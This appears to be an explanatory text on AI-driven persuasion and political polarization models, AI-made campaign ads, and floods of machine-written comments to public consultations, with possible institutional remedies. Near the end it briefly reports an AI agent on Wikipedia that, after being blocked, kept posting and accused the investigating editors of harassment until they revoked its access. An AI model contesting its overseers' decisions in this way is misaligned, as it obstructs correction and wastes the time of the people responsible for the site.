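Unlike the developer, who needs to win only once, a government or party that will need majorities for years also has to consider how divided it wants the public to be in the meantime. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models that choice.

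### Why an elite might prefer a divided public

In the model, an elite prefers one of two policies, but events may later make it prefer the other. It can enact a policy only if at least half the public supports it. The elite can pay to shift support, and the cost rises faster than the size of the shift, so moving 20% of the public costs more than twice as much as moving 10%. Opinion then stays where it is until somebody pays to move it again.

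Kunievsky proves that such an elite never moves opinion towards consensus. Once half the public supports a policy, the elite can enact it. Winning over more people would cost money, bring no further benefit now, and make it harder to reverse course later. If support stays near one half, the elite can switch by persuading very few people if it later wants a different policy.

Polarization in this model means an even split between two policies, however hostile or far apart the two sides are. A public split equally between people who want 50 houses and people who want 51 is as polarized as one split between none and 200. Even a well-meaning elite can want such a split, because a government that expects new evidence to change its mind has the same reason to avoid a large majority for its current policy.

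### A two-period example

Suppose that the elite values two periods equally and gains 1 in each period that it gets the policy it wants, and that shifting a share *x* of the public costs *kx*². At the start, 90% of people support the policy the elite wants, but there is a 50% chance that the elite will want the other policy in the second period.

If the elite leaves opinion alone and later changes its mind, it has to bring support down from 90% to 50%. At *k* = 25 this would cost 25 × 0.4² = 4, more than the policy is worth, so the elite would give up. At *k* = 4 it would cost 4 × 0.4² = 0.64, leaving a gain of 0.36. The table compares leaving opinion alone with the best alternative that would make a later reversal possible or cheaper.

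| *k* | Choice now | Benefit now | Cost now | Expected gain later if the elite wants the same policy | Expected gain later if it wants the other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Leave support at 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 25 | Move it to 70% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Leave support at 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.68 |
| 4 | Move it to 77% | 1 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.79 |

When persuasion is expensive (*k* = 25), the elite does not try to change public opinion. When it is cheaper (*k* = 4), the elite pays to turn 13% of the public against a policy that it is currently enacting. It may later need to shift opinion by 40 points, and two small shifts cost less than one large one, so it makes about a third of the shift now and waits to learn whether it needs the rest.

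As *k* falls from 25, the elite does nothing until *k* reaches about 9.4, then moves support straight to 77%. Lowering *k* further does not change that figure in this example. With no final period, however, the elite has reason to keep intervening, and opinion stays at 50% if it gets there. In Kunievsky's simulations of that case, cheaper persuasion makes the elite intervene from a wider range of starting points and reach an even split sooner.

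An elite has a stronger reason to act when the public opposes the policy it wants. If only 10% supported that policy, then at *k* = 4 the elite would pay 0.64 to raise support to 50% immediately. It could then choose either policy in the second period without persuading anyone.

AI may also help elites predict which policy they will want. If the chance of a change were 10% instead of 50%, the elite in the example would move support only from 90% to 86%. But Kunievsky finds that better forecasts can also give an elite more reason to keep opinion near the point where it can switch back, if it knows its present policy is a temporary exception.

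Cheap persuasion therefore makes majority decisions easier to reach in this model but consensus rarer. Much of this is due to the voting rule, because the elite wants support to be close to whatever level decides the outcome. If a policy needed 80% support and the alternative otherwise stayed in force, the elite should, by the same reasoning, prefer support near 80%, which is much closer to consensus.

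### Two elites that take turns

An even split in public opinion is less attractive to an elite that will soon hand over power, because its rival can switch policies just as easily. In Kunievsky's second model, two elites that always want opposite policies alternate in government, and whichever is in power can pay to shift opinion.

Suppose the governing party wants a policy with 60% support, the opposition will govern in the second period, and benefits, costs and odds are as before. The opposition will spend at most 1 to overturn a majority, so the governing party can protect its policy by building a majority that would cost more than 1 to overturn. This protection is useful only half the time, because if the governing party's aim changes, so does the opposition's, and the large majority then supports what the opposition wants.

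| *k* | Majority that deters the opposition | Cost of building it from 60% | Total if the party builds it | Total if it stays at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 9 | 83% | 0.49 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 1 |

As persuasion gets cheaper and *k* falls from 25 to 9, the governing party builds a larger majority, because the opposition could too easily overturn a smaller one. At *k* = 4 only unanimity would be safe, so the party leaves support at 60%, and the opposition lowers it to 50% if it wants the other policy. Cheaper persuasion therefore makes the public more united at first and then more divided. Kunievsky's long-run simulations also end in an even split when persuasion is cheap enough, since neither side can deter the other.

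Both elites in the model have the same persuasion technology. If only the governing party has better AI, with *k* = 4 against the opposition's 25, a 70% majority is still safe and costs just 0.04 to build. The party would even raise support from 40% to 70%, whereas with equal technology at *k* = 25 it would stop at 50%. If the opposition has the advantage instead, the governing party can't protect its majority and leaves it at 60%. Unequal access can therefore produce more agreement than equal access, but the agreement is on what the better-equipped side wants.

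The models themselves may not be the main source of inequality, since Hackenburg and colleagues got a small, free model to persuade about as well as a large commercial one. Buying people's attention still takes money.

### When rivals reveal more

In Kunievsky's model, elites push opinion one way or the other, and nobody learns which policy is better. But competition between persuaders can help people learn. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) study rivals who try to influence a decision by choosing what evidence to produce. A rival can choose a test that is likely to give a convenient result, but can't falsify the result.

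Suppose that 40 of every 100 building sites are safe, and a council approves a site only if it is at least 80% sure the site is safe. With no evidence, it would refuse them all. A developer commissions a test that passes every safe site and one in six unsafe ones. Forty safe sites and ten unsafe ones pass, so the council is exactly 80% sure that each of these sites is safe, and it approves all 50.

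Suppose an opponent of building can also commission tests, and gains whenever the council refuses a site. The opponent will look for a test that exposes some of the ten unsafe sites, and the developer will look for one that gets approval for some of the sites the council is about to refuse. As long as the council is unsure about a site, one of them can gain from more evidence. The only stable outcome is for the council to know which sites are safe and approve those 40.

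The result holds only under strong conditions, and the published paper concludes that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general. In the working paper of the same title, Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that evidence is free and that each rival can run any test, including one aimed at exactly the cases the other's test missed. Each rival can then add information but cannot remove any. Rivals with directly opposed interests disclose everything, provided each has enough to gain from further tests. If their interests are only partly opposed, competition can still leave the decision-maker worse off, because the rivals may fail to coordinate on what to reveal.

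A laboratory experiment gives the basic idea some support. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) found that two competing senders who revealed evidence publicly, one after the other, disclosed more in total than a single sender.

In a real planning dispute, the main difficulty is that evidence costs money. A resident with a chatbot can find a weak assumption in the developer's flood survey, but cannot commission a new survey for the price of a subscription. AI has cut the cost of arguing about evidence much more than the cost of collecting it. If only the developer can pay for tests, the ten unsafe sites may still get approval, even if both sides write well.

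### Readers with little attention

The council in this example also reads every result without effort. In *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, Jain and Whitmeyer (2019) examine what happens when learning takes attention, using the example of a doctor choosing between two drugs whose makers decide how much research to publish. Skimming all of one month's research relevant to general practice would take about 600 hours, according to a study they cite.

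Jain and Whitmeyer show that if reading takes a doctor enough effort, competition can make two drug companies publish everything the doctor would want to read. Such a doctor studies only one of the two drugs. If its maker holds something back, the doctor can study the other drug instead and choose just as well, so the company gains nothing by withholding it. When reading takes no effort, or almost none, full disclosure is no longer a stable outcome.

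The doctor still makes mistakes, because limited attention keeps the doctor from reading enough to be certain about either drug. The model also assumes that the effort of reading depends on how much the doctor learns, not on how much the companies publish, so a company can't hide a bad result under a thousand pages. In practice, a company with a chatbot could do that, so the optimistic result is of little help to a council that must read every page it receives.

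Having AI read arguments for us might save time but favour the most persuasive ones. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) tests how well different framings of an issue survive when AI systems pass them to one another. It calls a framing strong if people find it persuasive, whether or not it is accurate. Competition with other framings reduced the survival of weak framings by 15 percentage points and of strong ones by 3, though this difference could be due to chance.

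### How well do the assumptions hold?

In Kunievsky's model, the elite pays to shift opinion now because the shift lasts into the next period. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about a seventh of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If opinion faded that much between the example's two periods, moving support from 90% to 77% would cost 0.07 and save only about 0.03. The elite would do best to move support by about three points, most of which would soon disappear. It could repeat the message, but it would have to pay each time, so it might as well wait until it knew which policy it wanted.

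Persuasion may not have become cheap enough either. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), the source of the estimate that AI cuts the cost of persuading a voter by a quarter to a half, concludes that campaigns can still expand traditional methods much more easily than AI persuasion. If *k* started at 25, an invented figure, a saving of that size would bring it down to between 12 and 19, and the elite in the example would still do nothing. Persuasion could therefore get much cheaper without changing what elites do.

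The model doesn't account for people resenting attempts to persuade them. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to evaluate a described campaign that wanted to contact them about an issue they cared about. The campaign used either a human or a chatbot, and either offered information or openly tried to persuade. In both countries, people found the chatbot less acceptable than the human and a greater threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid future contact. Open persuasion had similar effects when compared with offering information.

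These participants only imagined the conversation, and they were told it would involve a chatbot. A campaign that hid its use of a chatbot might avoid the penalty until somebody found out. People can also dislike being persuaded and still change their minds, as those who argued about conspiracy theories did after being warned of the AI's aim. But the elite in the example gains only 0.11 by moving opinion in advance, so it would be better off doing nothing if the resulting loss of trust were worth slightly more than a tenth of the policy's value. Voters might be especially angry to learn that a government had been campaigning against its own policy.

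The model's restriction to two fixed policies also matters. A government that has second thoughts about a popular new road can propose a shorter one, add a toll or delay construction. In the model it has to keep the policy or reverse it completely, which makes insurance more valuable than it would usually be. When policy has more than one dimension, a politician can also split a majority by raising another issue, as Ruth did with the buses. That may take only one good argument aimed at the right person, whereas Kunievsky's elite has to persuade a share of the whole public.

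The model is most convincing as an account of what an elite would want if it could change people's opinions cheaply, lastingly and without being noticed. Today's AI does not fully meet any of these conditions.

### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns have nonetheless started to spend heavily on AI-made advertising. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), they had spent just under $80 million on at least 164 such ads by early September, up from about $20 million on 33 ads in May. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the total had reached more than $137 million for 220 videos by 11 October, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*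 (Deck, 2026) put the total at $187 million.

Most political advertising still did not visibly involve AI. The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) put all spending on political ads at almost $3 billion by 9 August, so the AI-made ads it had identified by early September accounted for less than 3%. The true share is higher, since no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI and researchers miss the less obvious cases. These sums also cover only what campaigns paid to show the ads, so they are little help in estimating how much AI saved in making them.

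Republicans used the technology much more than Democrats did, and their campaigns and groups accounted for 88% of the spending in the October count. In *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans told Axios that AI-made ads were cheaper and easier to produce than traditional ones. Democrats could have bought similar tools, and PolitiFact reports that both parties used AI in the Texas primaries. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, attributes the gap to Republicans' more favourable view of AI.

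One ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed an AI-generated version of the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented speech about God and gender. Talarico replied that the ads were lies. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, rivals can choose their evidence but not fabricate it, and the audience learns more about its decision when they compete. But Talarico's reply could at best return voters to what they knew before the ad. Ridout told Rogelberg that some voters may respond to such ads by deciding to believe nothing, which would make true evidence less useful too.

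In *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, published shortly before the election, Dale Leal (2026) wrote that the effects of these ads on voters and society were still unknown. Even clear evidence that the ads won votes would not confirm Kunievsky's model, since any campaign wants votes whether or not it benefits from a divided public. A better test would be whether parties whose policies have large majority support spend money to reduce that support.

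## What happens when machine-written comments flood a public consultation?

Campaigns can target the officials making a decision as well as voters. Voters can ignore advertising, but officials who have asked for the public's views are supposed to consider what they receive. Flooding is a rise in the number or complexity of submissions that strains the body receiving them. One of the largest floods in Britain contained no arguments. Flooding can delay a decision while staff read the submissions, give officials a false picture of what the public wants, or make people lose trust in the process. Any of these can happen without the others.

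### What a comment is for

Federal agencies in the United States usually make regulations through notice and comment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the steps in *Tax Regulations* (2026). An agency publishes a proposed rule and gives the public time to comment. It then publishes the final rule, with its response to the comments, at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

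The purpose of a public consultation is to let people tell the agency what a rule might do or suggest a better one. The agency has to consider every relevant point, but it doesn't have to change the rule each time somebody objects. Officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, told GAO that their legal duties are the same however many comments arrive.

A comment in a public consultation is meant as information, not as a vote. Suppose an agency proposes a safety rule for electric scooters, and 5,000 people write that it would cost too much. One more person writes that the rule's definition of a scooter also covers some wheelchairs. That comment should change the text of the rule. The other 5,000 all make the same point, though they also show that many people care about it. They don't show that most of the public objects, because commenters choose to take part and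 are not a random sample.

Most proposals attract little attention. GAO picked ten proposed tax regulations at random and found that one had received 11,050 comments, while half had received 11 or fewer. When thousands of comments arrive, officials may find it hard to ignore the number, especially if they hold elected office or hope to.

Public consultations were receiving floods of fake comments before chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, and received about 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that submitted millions of comments against the rule, many in the names of people who had never agreed to them. A college student had submitted more than seven million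 comments supporting the rule under invented names.

### The South Coast air district

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. People could still have bought gas heaters. The district estimated that the cleaner air would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. In June 2025 its board rejected the rules seven to five and sent them back to a committee.

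Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 messages opposing the rules, compared with fewer than ten for most items on its agenda. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, GovTech's reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the messages to CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He did not tell the newspaper who had paid for the campaign.

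The number of messages does not show that they were fake. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If each message came from a different person, about one in 25 of those contacted responded, which a well-run campaign might achieve honestly.

Staff found more reason for doubt in the messages themselves. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one message thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that the officer's own agency had written. Several had come from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Staff asked 172 of the people named on the messages whether they knew about them. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent the messages and three said they knew nothing about them.

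Unless those three had forgotten, the campaign submitted at least some comments without the consent of the people named. It is hard to tell from the replies how many. The share of the 172 messages that were false could be anywhere from under 2%, if everyone who stayed silent had sent one, to nearly 99%, if none of them had. At the same response rate, contacting all 20,000 people would produce about 580 replies. That would be more informative, but the replies could still be biased, because people who had never heard of the campaign might be more or less likely to reply than people who had clicked a button months earlier.

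It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the messages. The Los Angeles Times pointed to the company's advertising but said nobody had established how it used AI in this campaign. Clevinger has since told the newspaper and Takemura that CiviClick did not use AI for the campaign, although it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. An adviser at the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts the denial. The best evidence of deception is that some messages carried the names of people who hadn't sent them, which would be just as serious if a person had written the messages.

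The effect on the vote is uncertain too. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the messages had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored article in a trade magazine that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", but a consultant who sells campaigns has an interest in saying so. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so even a small influence could have decided it.

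But board members were under a lot of other pressure. Klink told the newspaper that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules, along with a Democratic candidate for governor. In the weeks before the vote, a federal prosecutor warned the board that his office would challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the board's meeting, and many of those who opposed the rules worried about the expense of adapting their homes. No one has shown that the messages changed any particular member's vote.

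In March 2026, 22 state and local elected officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate an alleged astroturfing campaign, meaning an organised campaign made to look like spontaneous public opinion (Sierra Club, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026). They also asked for an investigation of a second campaign, against air-quality rules in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people had told a newspaper that they never sent the comments submitted in their names. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote about the case that month, and the district's attempt to verify the messages had been inconclusive.

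The doubts make it harder for the committee that got the rules back to find a compromise that enough people will accept, because it may be working from a false picture of opinion. If thousands of residents really object to the fees, lowering the fees might win the two votes the rules need. But if most of the messages are false, the committee could weaken the rules and satisfy almost nobody except whoever paid for the campaign.

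### Bots without arguments

In October 2023 the British government asked for views on banning tobacco sales to anyone born from 2009 onwards and on discouraging children from vaping. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses. The government identified 90,835 of them as the work of bots and analysed the other 27,921.

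Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore examined the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. Almost all the bots concentrated on whether to restrict disposable vapes, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). The table shows how much difference the bots would have made, using the paper's figures as reported in Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026).

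| | With the bots | Without the bots |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to the consultation | 118,756 | 27,921 |
| Majority view on restricting disposable vapes | 81.3% against | 79.6% in favour |

The bots gave officials no arguments to read. Every flagged response left all 27 of the form's written-comment boxes empty, and all but two answered only three multiple-choice questions. An official looking only for new information would have learned nothing from them. Leaving them in could do harm only if somebody treated the consultation as a vote.

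This makes the case weak evidence about machine-written argument. Some news reports, including Bowthorpe (2026), *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, called the senders AI bots. But the paper does not state what technology the senders used, as Bot Mutiny points out, and ticking the same boxes 90,000 times doesn't require a language model. We also don't know who was responsible. Maani and Gilmore think the size and consistency of the effort suggest a coordinated campaign, but they could not trace it to a company or anyone else.

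The bots were also easy to detect. Their data did not fit the route the form takes a person through, and they sent many identical responses in quick succession from a few internet addresses. The health department removed these responses before making its decision, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's work because it has not published its detection methods and refused to release the technical data.

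A campaign with a chatbot could have done more damage. Suppose each bot had also written 100 words of its own in one of the boxes. Officials would have received about nine million extra words, or some 600 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. They used software to group individuals' written answers by theme, then reviewed the groups and sample quotations, so they wouldn't have read most of the extra words. But the campaign's reasons would still have dominated those themes, just as its ticks would have dominated the totals.

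Varied text would also have removed one of the signs that the responses came from bots. The government excluded the responses it had "unambiguously identified" as automated, so the 27,921 it kept may include some from better-disguised programs. Maani told The Guardian that future campaigns could be harder to detect, and that nobody knows about the ones that go undetected.

### How long the reading takes

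Spending three minutes on each of the 20,000 messages would have taken the South Coast staff 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour days, which is more than half a working year for one person. For comparison, officials across the British government spend about 75,000 days a year analysing consultation responses by hand, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025). One such flood would add little to that total, but it could occupy a small agency for months.

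The figure holds only if each message needs reading. Interest groups have long given their members a template to sign, and an official who has read a template once can recognise the next copy in seconds. Officials can't use this shortcut when chatbots write the comments. IRS officials told GAO that AI writes a different comment for each person even when everyone is making the same point.

An IRS proposal in December 2023 on a tax credit for clean hydrogen drew 29,989 comments after interest groups handed out templates. An August 2023 proposal on reporting sales of cryptocurrency and other digital assets drew 44,821, and some of those commenters said they had used AI. The next table first gives the reading time if every comment takes three minutes. It then gives the time if nine in ten are recognisable copies that take five seconds each. The reading speeds and the share of copies are invented,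 and none of these agencies reported how long its staff spent reading.

| Proposal | Comments | Hours if all need reading | Hours if nine in ten are recognisable copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Coast gas heaters | 20,000 | 1,000 | 125 |
| IRS clean hydrogen | 29,989 | 1,499 | 187 |
| IRS digital assets | 44,821 | 2,241 | 280 |

On these assumptions, rewording the copies multiplies the work by eight without adding any new points. It also shifts the burden from writers to readers. When a letter took two hours to write and three minutes to read, writers spent 40 hours for every hour officials spent reading. With a chatbot that produces the letter in two minutes, writers spend 40 minutes.

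The IRS has software that finds near-identical comments, and it helped with the digital assets proposal. Officials have used it for only about five regulations, partly because setting it up can take longer than sorting by hand. They cannot tell which comments people wrote with AI, but they need to answer any comment that makes a distinct point, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

GAO found little of the delay that a flood of comments might be expected to cause. Treasury and IRS officials said the volume of comments had not substantially changed how long either regulation took, and that they had enough staff at the time. GAO warns that the IRS could be unprepared for a larger flood because it has no policy on mass comments or on comments written with AI.

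### Eighty-four possible floods

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) made the most systematic attempt to find out how widespread the problem is. For *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, they searched 12 countries for government services where AI might have increased the number or complexity of requests. They used language models for much of the search, and people checked every case. They counted a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and officials or another reputable source said AI was involved. Of 2,288 candidates, 84 met these criteria, and they came from 11 of the 12 countries.

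In 87% of the cases, people used language models to write legally sophisticated text and did the rest of the process themselves. Requests had become more complex in 90% of cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. In a German case about lawsuits over social benefits, some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages, a problem that limiting the number of submissions would not solve.

Only about a quarter of the cases concern public consultations, requests for official documents and other ways of taking part in government. Most of the rest concern services such as courts and benefits. The consultations include ones on local development plans in Britain, environmental assessments in Germany and a national energy plan in Japan.

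Schmitz and colleagues warn that their collection cannot show how common flooding is or how much of any increase AI caused. Demand for public services rises for many reasons, and in some of their cases it was already rising before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They also included only cases that somebody had blamed on AI. This could leave out many real floods, especially where people fill in short forms and an AI-assisted entry looks like any other, and could include increases that officials wrongly blamed on AI. In 69% of the cases, the claim that AI was responsible came at least partly from government officials, who see the submissions but may also want a larger budget.

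Still, AI is probably adding to the workload in at least some places, because so many separate bodies in 11 countries are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. The effects so far are moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and calls for more money, but the strain was modest compared with that from earlier mass campaigns. Some consultations coped by dismissing similar responses in batches. This saves time, but a resident with a real point can go unheard if a chatbot has phrased it like everyone else's.

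### Doubts about real comments

Suspicion of machine-written comments can last after a flood of them ends, and it also affects people who wrote their own. After the IRS asked for views on digital assets, some commenters complained that others had "spammed" the agency with AI-written submissions, making their own concerns harder to hear. In North Carolina, Takemura reports, two county commissioners replied to emails that appeared to come from constituents in favour of a gas pipeline, but the constituents had not sent the emails and were confused by the replies. CiviClick was involved in that campaign as well. After such an experience, a commissioner may hesitate to answer later emails, including real ones.

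In Southern California, each side now has a reason to distrust the outcome. Supporters of the rules question whether the opposition was genuine. Residents who did worry about the price of a new heater, including those who came to the meeting to say so, may be dismissed as part of a fake campaign. People accept losing a vote more easily when they believe the other side really had more support, and a new proposal from the committee will have to overcome doubts about that as well as the original disagreement.

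The possibility that AI wrote the comments is enough to make people doubt what they read, even without proof. But the evidence for this loss of trust consists of complaints and warnings. Nobody in these cases measured trust before and after a flood, so we can't say how much the agencies lost or whether catching the fakes restores it. Britain's health department says its handling of the vaping bots shows that its controls worked.

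### People who could not write before

Many of the extra submissions come from people who are entitled to make them. In most of the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected, ordinary users were acting in good faith. Dealing with a government takes effort even for someone with a strong case. People have to find out which rules apply, fill in forms, meet deadlines, and explain the same problem to one office after another. A chatbot can already put a regulation into plain language and draft a formal complaint. According to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite, about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini are for help dealing with government.

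Demand usually rises when making a request takes less effort, with or without AI. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports went up by 33%, presumably about problems that already existed. Some governments deliberately keep procedures difficult to limit how many people claim what they are owed. A new backlog at a benefits office may come from people who already needed help but had been put off by the effort of applying.

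The gain to a consultation is clearest when new participants know something that nobody else has mentioned. A tenant in an old building in Los Angeles, for example, might work nights and speak little English, but know that the wiring would not support an electric heater and that the landlord will not replace the wiring. With a chatbot's help, the tenant can explain this to the air district in a few minutes. If no landlord or heating company has raised the problem, that message would help the people drafting the rule more than another thousand about the fees. It might also help them find a version that more board members could support, such as one that gives old buildings longer to comply.

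Whether this happens depends on what the chatbot does with the tenant's request. If it is only asked to object to the rule, it will probably reword the familiar arguments about price, and the detail about the wiring may never reach the district even though the tenant has commented. IRS officials described comments like this, which make the same point in different words. They take as long to read as comments with new information but add none.

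Counting submissions is not enough to distinguish the two outcomes. An agency could compare the number of distinct points it received with the number of comments, but neither GAO nor Schmitz and colleagues report these figures. Schmitz and colleagues note that there is no evidence that claimants in the German benefits lawsuits have become more likely to win. The extra lawsuits could still be beneficial, because if courts receive 50% more cases and uphold the same share, 50% more people receive money they were owed. If nearly all the extra cases fail, the main result is a longer wait for everyone.

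Measures against flooding can shut out people who have only just become able to take part. Bot Mutiny reports that Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos, commenting on the vaping consultation, said anything that blocks bots also puts an obstacle in front of genuine participants. Requiring proof of identity might have stopped messages in other people's names from reaching the South Coast board, but it would also have given the tenant another form to fill in after a night shift.

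## How can institutions cope with more argument than they can read?

An identity check like the one the tenant might have faced makes comments harder to send. An agency can also deal with comments faster by labelling them, sorting them with software or ignoring how many there are. In the 84 possible floods that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments introduced AI tools in 21 cases, put obstacles in users' way in 14 and made small changes to the design of the service in 13.

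### Fees, limits and appointments

The fastest remedy is to make submissions harder to send. A government that already takes payments can add a fee at short notice. Australia considered bringing back a fee for requesting official documents after a wave of AI-generated requests. Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a consultation by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Schmitz and colleagues think such obstacles will probably stop most floods of submissions, as they have in the past.

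However, obstacles mostly deter people who are poor or uncomfortable with computers. If the South Coast air district had charged $2 per message, the 20,000 messages against its rules would have cost $40,000. An industry with a lot at stake could easily have repaid the senders, while the tenant would have had to pay the $2 out of pocket. A fee restores part of the signal that effort used to give, since people who pay must care a little, but whether they pay also depends on how much money they have.

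Obstacles can also let bots through or keep people out. The picture puzzles that websites use to block bots no longer do so reliably. Requiring an appointment at an office would stop a chatbot, but also a tenant who works nights.

A narrower obstacle can do less harm. In the Netherlands, where companies file objections to property valuations on behalf of owners, a reform stopped such middlemen from collecting fees on certain types of request. The reform removed a reason to file in bulk and charged owners nothing, though some may now have to object without help.

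### Checking who sent a comment

People log in to a secure portal with an account tied to a verified identity. The agency can then enforce a limit of one comment each and fill in details it already holds, which might save the tenant some typing. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, but the quality varies widely, and connecting it to a service takes money and time that an agency overwhelmed by comments doesn't have.

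Such a portal makes impersonation much harder, but real residents can still log in and submit letters that a chatbot wrote for them. They may agree with every word, so it isn't obvious that an agency should stop them.

Some people with a stake in a rule will not want to identify themselves. Marcum and Paine's *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) discusses a Census Bureau proposal to exclude undocumented immigrants from the count that decides how many seats each state gets in Congress. Few undocumented immigrants would log in to a government portal to object.

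A weaker option is to verify only that the sender is human. A bill before the US Congress, H.R. 9643, would require federal agencies to do this "to the greatest extent possible" for every electronic comment. That might have stopped the vaping bots, but people could still submit comments under someone else's name or paste in a chatbot's letter.

### Labelling mass comments

H.R. 9643 would also make agencies label mass comments in a form that both people and software can read. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), which the chair of the House Oversight Committee offered in July, defines mass comments as organised submissions of many identical or "substantively identical" comments from different people.

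Each agency would have a year to adopt a policy on how it posts and considers computer-generated comments, which would not need a label. GAO would have two years to report on how to identify such comments, how common they are and how they affect rulemaking.

A label places no burden on commenters and excludes nobody. The bill would not change agencies' duty to consider mass comments. But it would not save officials much reading, because they have to work out which comments belong together before they can label them, and chatbot rewording makes that difficult. The label would be more useful to journalists and other outsiders who want to know how much of a large total came from one campaign.

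The bill's definition of a computer-generated comment is also hard to apply. It covers comments whose "substance" comes primarily from software, but an official who sees only the letter can't tell where its substance came from. The substance is the tenant's if the tenant tells a chatbot about the wiring and the chatbot writes every sentence of the letter, but not if the tenant just asks for a letter against the rule and the chatbot supplies the reasons.

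The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would have let agencies publish one sample of each mass comment, along with the number of similar ones. The substitute text drops this option. A single sample is easier for the public to read, but it would hide any points that individual commenters had added.

The committee approved an amended bill by 24 votes to 19 on 22 July 2026. Only Republicans voted for it and only Democrats voted against it, according to Legis1. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists no later step, so the bill would still have to pass the full House and the Senate. The bill's sponsor, Clay Higgins, said work on it began before AI, when identical comments turned out to come from false profiles, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026).

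### Wikipedia's rules on machine-written discussion

Wikipedia goes further than labelling. Its volunteer editors settle disputes about an article by discussing them on its talk page until they reach a rough consensus, so a flood of machine-written argument there directly affects how they agree. The June 2026 version of Wikipedia's page on large language models strongly discourages editors from using a chatbot to write talk-page comments without saying so, and allows editors to hide comments that are obviously machine-written. Even people who know the site well describe the rule differently. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a post by the non-profit Wiki Education, describes it as an outright ban.

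The rule for articles is stricter. In March 2026, editors banned the use of language models to write or rewrite article text, except for translation and light copyediting of a person's own work. Their stated reason was that machine-written text often breaks the site's core rules, for example by including invented facts or sources. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* also quotes a complaint that more and more reports to administrators were about language models and that editors "were being overwhelmed".

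Hiding a comment takes much less time than answering it. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an AI agent that editors blocked in March 2026. The agent kept posting on its talk page, where it accused the editors investigating it of harassment and personal attacks, and cited the relevant policies. The editors could have gone on answering its complaints indefinitely, but they ended the exchange by revoking its access to the page.

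But editors now also have to argue about who used a chatbot. The Signpost's *Discussion report* (2025), from Wikipedia's community newspaper, noted a large increase in disputes involving language models. A significant share of the conduct complaints on one of the main noticeboards concerned chatbot misuse or accusations of it. Those complaints came before the 2026 ban, so they don't show how well it works.

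Accusations of using AI can be wrong. In an online discussion titled *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years says that somebody falsely accused them of adding AI text to an article, and that two formal complaints about it have so far not resolved the matter. This is a single case, described by only one side. People who write in a second language probably face a higher risk of such accusations, because they have more reason to get help from a chatbot.

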